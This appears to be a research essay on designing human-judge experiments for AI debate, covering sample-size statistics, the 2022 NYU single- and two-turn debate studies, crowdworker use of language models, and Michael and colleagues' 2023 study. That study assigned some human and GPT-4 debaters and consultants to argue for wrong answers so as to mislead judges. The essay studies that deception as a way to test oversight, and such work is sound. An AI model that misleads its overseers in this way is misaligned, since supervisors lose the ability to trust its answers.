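Two hypothetical groups of judges answer 100 questions, each with two possible answers. In the first group, every judge gets the same 70 questions right. In the second, each judge independently has a 70 per cent chance of being right on each question. Both groups average 70 per cent accuracy, but two judges in the first group always agree, while two in the second agree only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

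For questions with two answers, agreement converts directly into ρ. At 70 per cent accuracy,

ρ = (agreement − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58)

so full agreement gives ρ = 1, and 79 per cent agreement gives ρ = 0.5. In the unanimous group, the second judge on each question adds no information about accuracy, and neither does the fiftieth. The experimenter could have stopped at one judge per question and spent the rest of the money on new questions.

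The unanimous group would also be worse for training an AI system, because on 30 questions every judge picks the lie. High agreement is therefore a problem if the judges agree because the same misleading argument fooled them all.

### How many sessions per judge

If clustering were the only concern, every judge would serve once. But each new judge costs something to recruit, screen and train, and after that each session costs less. The number of sessions per judge that gives the most precise average for a fixed budget is

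*m* = √[(cost per judge ÷ cost per session) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

The formula balances two kinds of waste. If each judge does too few sessions, most of the money goes on training people who then judge very little. If each does too many, the money goes on more judgements from people whose typical accuracy the experimenter already knows fairly well.

If recruiting and training a judge costs as much as running ten sessions, and ρ is 0.1, the best number of sessions per judge is √(10 × 9), or about 9. For a crowdworker whose screening costs only as much as two sessions, it is √(2 × 9), or about 4. The table shows what the cost of 1,000 sessions would buy with trained judges.

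| Sessions per judge | Judges | Judgements | Worth in independent judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 | 66 | 330 | 236 |
| 9 | 52 | 468 | 260 |
| 20 | 33 | 660 | 228 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 163 |
| 90 | 10 | 900 | 91 |

Any number of sessions per judge from 5 to 20 loses at most about an eighth of the information compared with the best number, but the extremes are much worse. Ten judges who serve 90 times each produce ten times as many judgements as 90 judges who serve once, but give no better estimate of average accuracy.

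Finding exceptional judges, the "superjudges" that Irving and Askell proposed searching for, takes more sessions per person than measuring average accuracy. The Spearman–Brown formula, which *Power Contours* cites from research on personality and IQ tests, predicts how the reliability of a test rises with its length. For a judge's score over *m* sessions, the reliability is *m*ρ / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]. With ρ = 0.1, nine sessions give a reliability of 0.5, so half of the variation in judges' scores would be due to luck. Reaching 0.8 takes 36 sessions per judge, about four times as many as the best design for measuring average accuracy.

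### Using the same judges and questions in every condition

The calculation so far assumes that some judges see only debates and others only consultancies. If by chance the better judges end up in the debate group, debate looks better than it is. An experimenter can avoid this by having every judge see both debates and consultancies. A judge who is generally 10 points better than average then scores 10 points higher in both conditions, so the difference between them stays the same.

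Judd and colleagues distinguish between differences in participants' average scores and differences in how much the experimental condition affects them. When everyone serves in both conditions, the differences in average score drop out of the comparison, but the differences in effect remain. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* gives a worked example from reaction-time research in which differences in people's overall speed make up 29 per cent of the total variance and differences in the size of the effect make up less than 0.1 per cent. Testing everyone in both conditions would then remove nearly all of the variation between people from the comparison.

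Debate experiments can also be much more precise when each judge sees both conditions. Suppose 40 judges complete 20 sessions each, with the same spread of ability as before. If half of the judges see only debates and half see only consultancies, the standard error of the difference is about 4.8 points, and the experiment has roughly a 55 per cent chance of detecting a true gain of 10 points. If each judge instead sees ten debates and ten consultancies, and the true gain varies between judges with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error falls to 2.8 points and the chance of detecting the gain rises to about 95 per cent.

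This also changes how many sessions each judge should do, because the best number now depends on how much the gain from debate varies between judges. The gain may vary much less than their accuracy does. If its standard deviation is 5 points, a trained judge should do about 48 sessions, half in each condition, instead of nine. If it is 20 points, the best number is only about 12. So the case for using a few judges many times depends on whether debate helps different judges by similar amounts. Irving and Askell's conjecture that debate helps able judges and misleads weak ones is a reason to doubt that it does.

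If the debates cover easier questions than the consultancies, debate will look more effective than it is. Every question should therefore appear in both conditions, but with different judges, because what a judge hears in a debate could affect their judgement of the same question in a consultancy. The experimenter can do this by giving half of the judges question A as a debate and question B as a consultancy, and giving the other half the reverse.

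The difficulty of the questions then cancels out, but debate may help more on some questions than on others. For example, it may make a question easy if one quotation settles the answer, but not if the answer depends on the mood of a whole story. Suppose the gain from debate averages 10 points but varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 12 questions, the standard error of the average gain is at least 20/√12, or 5.8 points, however many judges there are. The chance of detecting the gain therefore cannot exceed about 40 per cent unless the experiment uses more questions. With 30 questions, the limit is just under 80 per cent.

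### Depth in place of numbers

A researcher can also reduce the number of judgements needed by making each one less noisy. The variance of a right-or-wrong judgement is largest at 50 per cent accuracy and shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent takes about 353 judgements per condition, but detecting a rise from 85 to 95 per cent takes about 137.

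Increasing the true effect helps even more. If better training or more time made the rise 74 to 94 per cent instead of 74 to 84, the number needed would fall from 256 to about 49. If hurried judges gained only 5 points, the number needed would rise to about 1,125.

Inattention shrinks the measured difference between conditions. If half of the judgements are guesses, accuracies of 74 and 84 per cent become 62 and 67 per cent, and the experiment needs about 1,430 judgements per condition instead of 256. Quick judgements can still take less time overall. At 90 seconds each, 1,430 of them take 36 hours, while 256 careful judgements of 20 minutes each take 85 hours. The two designs take the same time only when two-thirds of the quick judgements are guesses, because the experiment then needs about 3,400 of them per condition.

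That comparison favours the quick judgements, because it assumes that an attentive person gains as much from a debate in 90 seconds as in 20 minutes. If the argument takes ten minutes to follow, hurried judges may gain nothing from it, and adding more of them would not reveal a benefit. They may even side with whichever debater sounds more confident, in which case a larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the effect of confidence, not of the benefit of debate.

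### The case for studying few people closely

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether to study many people briefly or a few people at length. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, defend the second approach. They point out that Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered his law of forgetting by testing only himself, and that papers on vision still often report two or three observers, many of them members of the laboratory. Yet vision research has had much less trouble with replication than social psychology, which they explain partly by the fact that practised observers vary less from one another and from one occasion to the next. Normand (2016), in *Less Is More*, likewise blames much of psychology's trouble on comparisons between groups and recommends intensive study of individuals.

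In this approach, each person is a complete experiment and each additional person is a replication. If 10 out of 12 people show an effect, that is good evidence that it is common, since chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided only about 2 per cent of the time. Smith and Little also simulated a response-time experiment with four people, some or all of whom had the effect, and 400 trials per person in each condition. Tests on each individual detected the effect more than 90 per cent of the time in those who had it. A standard test on the group average, which doesn't show whether people differ, did nearly as well when all four had the effect, but its power dropped to about 30 per cent when any of them lacked it.

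Debate researchers have reason to worry about this kind of mixture, but it is hard to run enough trials with each judge. A response-time trial takes about a second, and one person can complete hundreds in an afternoon. Showing that a single judge's accuracy rises from 74 to 84 per cent would take about 512 sessions with that judge, or more than 170 hours at 20 minutes each. With ten sessions in each condition, the standard error of one judge's gain is about 18 points, so a judge who truly gains 10 points will quite often appear to lose. Twenty judges with 20 sessions each are therefore not 20 replications in Smith and Little's sense. Their method would suit debates only if the effect were very large, or if the judge's task were short enough to repeat hundreds of times.

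*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* argues against small samples because underpowered studies usually miss a true effect and detect it only when chance exaggerates it. With 50 independent judgements per condition, an experiment would have only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 74 to 84 per cent. The observed gain would have to reach about 16 points to be statistically significant, so every significant result would overstate the true 10-point gain by more than half.

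The best direct evidence on whether to use more people or more trials per person comes from Miller (2023), *How Many Participants?*. Miller simulated small experiments by sampling from eight large sets of reaction-time data, keeping the total number of trials constant. For 14 of the 19 effects, many people with few trials each gave more power than few people with many trials each. The choice made little difference for four effects, and few people with many trials worked better for one. In one comparison, under a very strict test, 20 people with 10 trials per condition detected the difference in speed between recognising words and rejecting non-words 57.8 per cent of the time, while 10 people with 20 trials per condition detected it 11.5 per cent of the time.

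Practice explains much of this pattern. The difference between words and non-words roughly halved after 100 trials, so extra trials measured a weaker effect. The exception was semantic priming, where people recognise a word faster after seeing a related one. This effect was close to zero in the first two trials per condition and reached full size only after 10 to 20. It is unclear whether judging debates resembles the word effect or the priming effect. If judges have to learn how to use a debate, for example by noticing which objections a debater has left unanswered, an experiment where each person judges only once will miss the benefit.

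Miller also assumed that a trial costs the same whoever performs it, which is reasonable for online workers on an hourly wage but not for judges who need training. The advantage of using more people also depends on how much they differ. *Power Contours* describes simulations in which everyone has an effect in the same direction, and power stays almost constant when the experimenter uses fewer people and gives each of them more trials. A small group of judges is therefore a reasonable choice if debate helps every judge at least a little, but the number of judges matters much more if debate helps some and harms others.

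### Google's study of raters and items

AI developers who pay people to rate model outputs face a related choice between collecting one rating on each of many items and collecting many ratings on each of a few. In a Google Research post, *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) concluded that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. They also found that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the developer divides them well between items and raters.

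The post summarises *Forest vs Tree*, a study by Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025). They built a simulator from real ratings, mostly of subjective qualities such as whether a comment is toxic or a chatbot's reply is safe. It generates answers from two imaginary models, one that matches the human ratings and one that is slightly worse. They then varied the number of items and the number of raters per item, and checked how reliably a statistical test could tell the models apart.

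Whether it was better to add raters or items depended on the measure. More raters per item usually helped to capture the full range of opinion, such as the difference between a comment that 55 per cent of people find toxic and one that 95 per cent do. More items were usually better for checking whether a model matches the majority. With a total of 2,500 toxicity ratings, the better model had higher accuracy in 86 per cent of simulations that used one rating on each of 2,500 comments, 70 per cent of those that used five ratings on each of 500 comments, and 41 per cent of those that used 100 ratings on each of 25.

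Other work on human ratings is also divided. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds cases where as many as 100 ratings per item gave more reproducible results than fewer ratings did.

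The advice to use more than ten raters does not directly apply to human-judge experiments. In Google's data, the raters supply the standard of correctness and their disagreement is part of what the developer wants to measure, whereas a debate experiment tests the judges against an answer key. For estimating average accuracy, a second judge on the same question is less useful than a judge on a new question, unless new questions and debates are expensive. This agrees with Google's result for accuracy, but the reason is simpler because the answer key doesn't change with the number of judges.

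Having several judges answer each question helps the experimenter find out where a protocol fails. An overall accuracy of 80 per cent could mean that judges are right 80 per cent of the time on every question, or that debate fails completely on a fifth of the questions. The experimenter can't distinguish these cases with one judge per question, but usually can with ten. The experimenter can also combine several judges' verdicts on a question by majority vote.

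*Forest vs Tree* does not account for clustering by rater, because its simulator treats each item's ratings as independent of all the others, although most raters rate many items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real raters, which preserves each rater's habits. In the toxicity data, where the same raters had rated batches of 20 comments, the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The study tested only certain budgets, with none between 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be anywhere from about twofold to tenfold. Both studies rest on simulations, and *Forest vs Tree* did not check its recommendations against new ratings because of the cost.

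The correction required data that identified each rater across items, and many public datasets leave out these identifiers. Debate researchers can avoid this problem by publishing every judgement with codes for the judge, question, transcript and debaters. Other researchers could then estimate each source of variation and plan the next experiment with measured values of ρ instead of a guess such as 0.1.

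## Many short judgements by crowdworkers

OpenAI's team gave up its plan to use Mechanical Turk workers as judges in 2019. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, based mostly at New York University, later ran an experiment much like the one OpenAI had planned. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) tested whether one written argument for each of two answers helps a hurried reader pick the right answer.

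### One argument for each answer

The questions came from a draft version of QuALITY. For each question, the team kept the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. Either at least three of five hurried readers had chosen that wrong answer, or most people who had read the whole story had named it as the best distractor.

Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for whichever answer the team assigned them, without knowing whether it was correct. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations from the story, called snippets, of up to 250 characters each. For each pilot judge who chose their answer, writers earned a bonus of 10 cents if the answer was right and 50 cents if it was wrong.

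To qualify as judges, Mechanical Turk workers needed at least 5,000 completed tasks and an approval rating of at least 98 per cent, and then had to score above 90 per cent on a short reading test. Of the 400 who took the test, 249 passed and 194 went on to judge.

Judges could study the question and both answers for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second timer. Starting the timer revealed the whole story and any help the condition allowed. Judges could click on a snippet to go to its place in the story. When the 90 seconds ran out, the text disappeared and they had 30 more seconds to answer. The screen then showed whether the answer was right.

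In the three conditions, judges saw the passage alone, the passage with snippets, or the passage with snippets and arguments. Every worker rotated through the conditions but never saw the same question twice. Three workers judged each question in each condition. The released data cover 1,472 questions from 112 stories, which at nine judgements per question makes about 13,000 judgements.

Judges earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents if they were right, which came to about $16.40 an hour at 65 per cent accuracy. About one task in ten was a catch trial, an easy question that tests whether the judge is paying attention. In the conditions with snippets or arguments, the team made catch trials by attaching material from a different question to the wrong answer. Judges could not continue if they had done at least five catch trials in a condition and got fewer than 60 per cent of them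 right.

The table gives the percentage of correct judgements, split by how the wrong answer had qualified.

| Why the wrong answer was tempting | Passage only | Passage and snippets | Passage, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fooled hurried readers | 70.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
| Readers of the full story named it | 62.5 | 72.3 | 67.7 |
| Both (about half of the questions) | 68.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 |

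In each row, snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, and adding arguments then lowered it by 2 to 5. With about 4,400 judgements per condition, the margin of error for a difference between conditions would be about 2 points if the judgements were independent, and somewhat more with clustering. A drop of 2 points could therefore be due to chance, but the experiment would almost certainly have detected a gain of 10 points from arguments, and probably one of 5.

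### A reply to each argument

The writers had worked separately, so neither argument answered the other, and Parrish and colleagues thought this might be why the arguments failed. In a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired new writers to rebut each of the existing arguments.

This time the team hired judges through the freelancing site Upwork instead of Mechanical Turk. It chose 32 of 144 applicants, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers, and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. The judges had up to five minutes per judgement and judged each question twice, first with the original arguments and then with the counter-arguments as well. In the comparison condition they saw only the passage and the snippets.

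Judges answered on a seven-point slider whose midpoint meant abstaining. Under the first bonus scheme, judges could expect to earn the most by abstaining when they were less than 60 per cent sure. The team found its judges too confident and raised this threshold to 75 per cent. These are the results, in per cent, for the second judgement.

| Best to abstain when | Judges saw | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
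|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 60 per cent sure | Passage and snippets | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| Less than 60 per cent sure | The same plus both rounds of arguments | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 |
| Less than 75 per cent sure | Passage and snippets | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
| Less than 75 per cent sure | The same plus both rounds of arguments | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 |

Excluding abstentions, judges' accuracy under the first bonus scheme was 81 per cent without arguments and 78 per cent with them. Under the second scheme it was 83 per cent either way. Judges who saw arguments under the first scheme were right 72.8 per cent of the time before the counter-arguments and 72.2 per cent afterwards. The team found no statistically reliable effect of the arguments, the counter-arguments or the bonus scheme on accuracy.

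This null result is weaker evidence than the first because so few people took part. Judging by the degrees of freedom that Parrish and colleagues report, the analysis included 13 judges. If the effect of arguments varied between judges with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error with 13 judges would be about 6 points, however many questions each answered. The 3-point loss under the first scheme would then be compatible with a true gain of 3 points, but not 10.

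### Why the arguments did not help

The two experiments are evidence against adding written arguments to well-chosen quotations, which is a narrower claim than the papers' titles suggest. They also support the simplest explanation, that debate does not help people judge, since skilled writers with a financial incentive produced the arguments and two different groups of judges got nothing from them. But the comparison condition already contained part of a debate, because the snippets were evidence that two opposing writers had picked to support their sides. These snippets did help. In the single-turn experiment, judges did 1 to 5 points better with the snippets and arguments than with the passage alone.

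The type of question may also matter. Four of the researchers reviewed the arguments for four stories and found that some questions had one plainly right answer, and writers on the wrong side had to lie or quote out of context. Other questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers could be defended, so there might be no lie for an argument to expose.

The time limit could explain the single-turn result. Two 500-character arguments total about 170 words and take about 40 seconds to read at an ordinary speed. The snippets could take even longer, and the judge also had a story to search. Yet the median judge spent 57 seconds on a question with arguments and 54 seconds on one without. Judges either skimmed the arguments or read them instead of the passage.

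Parrish and colleagues tested time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds in a pilot. The limit made almost no difference to accuracy, and the small gain from more time came mostly in the passage-only condition. In the main experiment, workers who spent longer on average were no more accurate. Neither check is decisive, because slow workers may be slow readers, and two minutes is far too short to read a story of 5,000 words or to think hard about a disputed passage. The two-turn experiment is better evidence, since its judges had five minutes, a limit based on how long good judges had taken in the pilot. Lack of time is therefore unlikely to explain why the arguments also failed in that experiment.

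The two-turn experiment also tested whether arguments had failed to help judges because they didn't answer each other. The researchers checked a sample of counter-arguments in case writers had ignored the instruction to reply and just written a better case for their own side. About 90 per cent of the counter-arguments for right answers and 85 per cent of those for wrong answers clearly responded to the opposing argument. One round of replies was not enough to help judges. A longer exchange might help, because in this experiment nobody had to defend a counter-argument and judges couldn't ask about points they hadn't understood.

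The judges' access to the passage is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the null results. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that the arguments may have added too little to what a judge could learn by skimming the story. Judges who had only the passage chose the right one of two answers about two-thirds of the time. A judge who can look up a quotation has little reason to rely on a stranger's account of it, especially when the stranger may be lying. Neither main experiment hid the passage in any condition, so the 2022 data don't test this explanation. If it is right, the null results apply to supervisors who can check the source themselves, but these are not the supervisors that scalable oversight is mainly concerned with.

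Workers' reports of distrust are consistent with this explanation. Of the 91 who completed a follow-up survey, 51 said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had mistrusted and ignored them, some from the start and others after being misled. The two groups were about equally accurate, but workers who said they read the snippets did better than those who didn't. The arguments still had some influence. Judges' chance of choosing an answer rose by about 1.2 points for every ten extra words in the argument for it, and by 4.2 points for each additional snippet. Arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, so favouring longer ones did not make judges more accurate.

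### What screening, pay and checks can repair

A reading test removes people who can't or won't read, but it doesn't select for judging skill. The passages in the single-turn screening test were under 200 words long, and nobody was trying to mislead the reader. The two-turn team came closer to selecting for skill by keeping the judges who scored best on the task itself, though a high score in a short pilot is partly luck.

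Immediate feedback can teach judges the format. Among workers who did at least 50 tasks in a condition, accuracy rose by about 4 points between the first ten tasks and the last ten. The rise was similar in all three conditions, so workers were probably learning to search a story quickly rather than to spot a misleading argument. Being told that an answer was wrong doesn't show a judge which sentence was misleading.

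The bonus only weakly discouraged guessing. A worker who guessed every answer would earn 35 cents per question on average, while a careful worker with 72 per cent accuracy would earn about 44. The extra 9 cents would take about a minute of work, and a guesser could finish a question in seconds. The study therefore also relied on catch trials to exclude guessers. With one catch trial in every ten tasks, a guesser would complete about 50 tasks in a condition before the 60 per cent rule applied, and would then have an even chance of passing the first check. About one guesser in five would still be working after ten catch trials.

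Most workers seem to have tried. The median score was 88.9 per cent among those who did at least five catch trials in a condition, and only 6.2 per cent of workers lost their qualification. But anyone who noticed that an argument was about something else could easily pass these trials, so passing them doesn't show that a worker could follow a subtle argument.

Bonuses can also change how willing judges are to commit to an answer. In the two-turn experiment, the stricter bonus scheme raised abstentions from about 7 per cent to about 20 per cent and reduced wrong answers. Money was only part of the change, because the team also reassured judges that they would not lose the job for abstaining often. Several judges had said they disliked seeming indecisive.

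All of these tools except the initial screening need an answer key, which supervisors would not have in real use. They could mix in questions with known answers, but that would only measure how well judges do on those questions.

### Workers who ask a language model

Parrish and colleagues collected their judgements before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Anyone repeating the experiment today would also have to worry about workers who paste the story into a language model and copy its answer. Guessing lowers accuracy, which an experimenter may notice, but answers copied from a good model would raise it. Suppose a protocol raises human accuracy from 68 to 78 per cent, but a fifth of the judgements come from a model that is right 95 per cent of the time in both conditions. Measured accuracy would then be 73.4 and 81.4 per cent, a gain of 8 points instead of 10.

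The size of this problem varies greatly between recruiting platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on privacy and drones with 50 people on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers, and 49 on Mechanical Turk. All had approval ratings above 98 per cent. Xu and Malkin flagged participants who admitted using a language model or whose copying and pasting suggested it, which came to 8 per cent on Prolific and 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk. They could not independently confirm who had used a model, and some of the workers who said they had may have been clicking at random. At a rate like Mechanical Turk's, the 10-point gain in the example would shrink to less than 2 points.

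*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct evidence on how often crowdworkers use AI. It matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all at least weekly users, with records of 712,930 of their submissions. About 68 per cent of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but its output contributed to only 1 per cent of submissions. The heaviest-using 5 per cent of workers accounted for 64 per cent of the AI-assisted submissions. Contamination at 1 per cent would reduce a 10-point gain by only 0.1 points.

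A judging experiment may face more than the average risk, however, because assistance was more common in longer and better-paid tasks. About half of the assisted submissions included choices, ratings or other exact answers, which Prolific's optional detector for open-ended text doesn't check. Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT use, although three-quarters of the workers who donated their histories regularly used another AI service too.

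The same records help explain why approval ratings are a poor screen. Researchers approved 99.6 per cent of the assisted submissions, about the same as for unassisted ones. They approved all 60 decided cases where the study's instructions were known to forbid AI. A worker can therefore use a chatbot regularly and keep a nearly perfect rating.

Programs that complete a study with no person involved are a separate concern. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 study led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It found suspected programs in 11 to 16 per cent of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1 per cent on the other platforms. Differences in quality between human respondents on different platforms mattered several times more than the suspected programs did. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating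 online survey data?* reports that Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool it used. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had earlier shown that AI agents could pass as survey respondents, objected that outsiders can't test the tool.

The preprint *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6 and 41 per cent of participants on seven platforms failed tests designed to detect AI, compared with 2.4 per cent of people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been careless humans, but carelessness would also be a problem in a judging experiment.

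AI agents can now pass nearly all traditional checks, according to the review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed language-model use, and 28 of the 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign. In Xu and Malkin's data, however, suspected language-model users took longer, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. Their comprehension check worked better than expected, with only 67.4 per cent of suspected users passing it, compared with 90.9 per cent of the others. This may be because people who asked a model to write their text clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves.

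Stopping people from pasting text can backfire. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29.4 per cent of the responses were one-word or irrelevant answers, and some participants seem to have bypassed the block. On Prolific, they asked 50 people not to use AI and flagged none of them, compared with 8 per cent in the ordinary version, but this difference could easily be chance. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend recruiting broadly for a first study and then inviting back only the participants who gave good data. This suits judging experiments, because the first study can consist of practice debates.

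### The case for short judgements

The single-turn experiment covered 1,472 questions, more than any experiment with hour-long sessions could cover, so its result doesn't depend on a few unusual stories. It was also cheap. At the stated rates, 13,000 judgements cost about $5,700 and the writers cost about as much again, excluding platform fees, screening and pilots. The judging took around 220 hours. Michael and colleagues' experiment with engaged judges took almost a year from first pilots to final results.

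The judges were strangers to the research team and had no stake in whether debate worked, unlike the OpenAI researchers who judged their own debates. They also seem to have differed little in skill. Among workers who had done at least ten tasks in each of two conditions, the correlation between their scores in the two ranged from 0.15 to 0.43. By the Spearman–Brown formula, even the highest of these correlations implies that stable differences between judges made up at most about 7 per cent of the variance in single judgements (ρ = 0.07), and less if the workers did more than ten tasks each. Repeated judgements by the same worker therefore add more information than they would at ρ = 0.1. The low figure may be partly due to the design, since 90 seconds of skimming gives a skilled judge little chance to do better than the others.

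Written arguments are also easy to reuse. Because the judges never spoke to the writers, another team can show the same texts to new people, with a different time limit or without the passage. Parrish and colleagues released the arguments and judgements for this purpose. The experiment can no longer be repeated exactly, because Amazon Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). Recent evidence about its workers had already given new teams good reason to use another platform.

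Short judgements work best for testing parts of a protocol that a person can absorb in a minute or two. Researchers could use them to find out whether three snippets help more than one, whether judges favour longer arguments, or whether marking quotations as genuine makes lies easier to spot. Short judgements can't show what happens when a judge questions a debater, notices an evasion and asks again.

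## Few judgements by engaged judges

The 2022 experiments collected thousands of hurried verdicts and found no benefit from written arguments. Michael and colleagues, a New York University group that included two of the 2022 researchers, instead ran 413 sessions with 19 people. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a Master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. All 19 served as both debaters and judges.

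The team collected its data from February to August 2023, after pilots in autumn 2022. The questions came from the hard half of QuALITY, and the team kept only those that every reader with the full text had answered correctly and that needed more than a sentence or two of context. The stories were old science fiction, so general knowledge was little help to a judge who had not read them. In 91 per cent of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a 45 to 55 per cent chance of being correct.

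### How a session worked

The judge read the question and two possible answers, then gave a probability for each. The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, then took turns. Between rounds, the judge wrote to them to ask questions, request a longer quotation or say what one side still had to prove. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the software highlighted the quotations as genuine. The judge saw the debaters' speeches only after both had been submitted, because liars often took longer to write and the delay would have revealed who was lying.

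In a consultancy, the adviser could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so a full round was the same length in both formats.

The judge decided when to stop, and received the score

*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who is certain and right scores close to 0. Answering 50–50 scores −1, and giving the correct answer only a 1 per cent chance scores −6.6. The rule rewards honesty about doubt. A judge who is really 80 per cent sure can expect −0.72 by reporting that figure, but −1.34 by claiming to be 99 per cent sure.

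The 0.05 penalty represents the judge's limited time. Without it, a judge could continue the debate until the debaters had quoted most of the story. For a judge who is 90 per cent sure, another round is worth the penalty if it will raise that confidence by about 2 percentage points. Judges earned an hourly wage, and the only reward for a good score was a place on a leaderboard.

The judge's questions were added because of problems in the pilots. In early versions, the debaters argued without any input from the judge until both agreed to stop. They repeated points they had already settled, nobody cleared up the judges' basic confusions, and honest debaters often stopped too soon because they overestimated how convincing they had been. Irving and Askell's first informal debate had failed in much the same way.

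In one published session, the judge's questions brought out evidence for the correct answer. In the story, a Russian spy called Pashkov sells small arms to two Cuban agents. One debater argued, correctly, that he wanted the agents as scapegoats for his own plan, and the other that he wanted them to cause trouble for the United States. After the opening statements, the judge gave the correct answer only a 30 per cent chance, complaining that its defender had not mentioned any weapons. The debater replied that the quotation did mention them, and the judge admitted the mistake. The judge then asked both sides for particular passages, which showed that Pashkov had planted the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car after the conversation on which the debater defending the wrong answer relied.

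In the debate, the judge finished 99 per cent sure of the correct answer and scored −0.11. The judge would have scored −1.74 by stopping after the first round. In a consultancy on the same question, with a dishonest adviser, the judge chose the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues picked these two sessions as illustrations, so they don't show how often debate works this well.

### Accuracy, confidence and differences between judges

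The team tested both humans and OpenAI's GPT-4 as debaters and as consultants. The judges were human in all four conditions. The margins of error below assume independent sessions, and calibration error is the average gap between judges' confidence and their accuracy.

| Condition | Sessions | Accuracy (per cent) | Margin of error (points) | Average rounds | Average score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
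| Human debate | 154 | 84 | ±6 | 2.7 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74 | ±9 | 4.0 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78 | ±9 | 3.8 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80 | ±9 | 4.2 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

Even perfect judges would not have scored 100 per cent, because some of the official answers were doubtful. After each debate, the debaters, who knew the story, rated the answer marked as correct. They called it a toss-up in about 10 per cent of cases and wrong in about 3 per cent. The team used these ratings to estimate a ceiling of about 92.5 per cent, and human debate scored 8.5 points below it. Human debate also missed OpenAI's 90 per cent target, which only an almost perfect judge could have reached.

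Debates took about a third fewer rounds than consultancies, but the text of an average debate was only about a tenth shorter because debaters used more of their allowance. Debaters revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story on average, so judges were not simply piecing it together from quotations.

The average scores are worse than the accuracies suggest. In three of the four conditions, judges would have scored higher, at −1, by answering 50–50 at the start and stopping. They were right at least 74 per cent of the time, but they were too confident when they were wrong, and one error at 99 per cent confidence lowers the score by more than several correct verdicts can make up. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95 per cent sure were right only 88 per cent of the time. Below 90 per cent confidence, judges of human debates tended to be too cautious, while judges of human consultancies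 were still too confident. This matters for supervision because judges who know when they are unsure can leave a question undecided.

Judges also differed in accuracy. The top two got all 36 of their human debates right, and the top half were each right at least 90 per cent of the time. Some of this was luck. With about eight human debates per judge, someone whose true accuracy is 84 per cent has a one-in-four chance of a perfect record. The team's own statistical model, which separates stable skill from luck, implies that about two-thirds of judges would score between 79 and 90 per cent in the long run. That corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.02 between two verdicts by the same judge. The estimate is rough because there were only 19 judges, but it gives little support to the idea that any of them were superjudges.

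In the same model, judges differed far more in AI consultancies. Some may have learned how to catch GPT-4 lying while others had not, though 76 sessions are too few to be sure.

### What practice and feedback taught

Judges learned the correct answer as soon as a session ended, then wrote down why they had been right or wrong. Michael and colleagues wanted to get as close as possible to a Nash equilibrium, where no participant could do better by changing strategy. Beginners' results are weak evidence about that equilibrium, because their mistakes may disappear after five sessions. Once everyone had finished with a story, the group also met to discuss sessions that had gone wrong. These meetings became regular only after participants had plenty of experience with human debates, so the discussions were mostly about consultancies and AI debaters.

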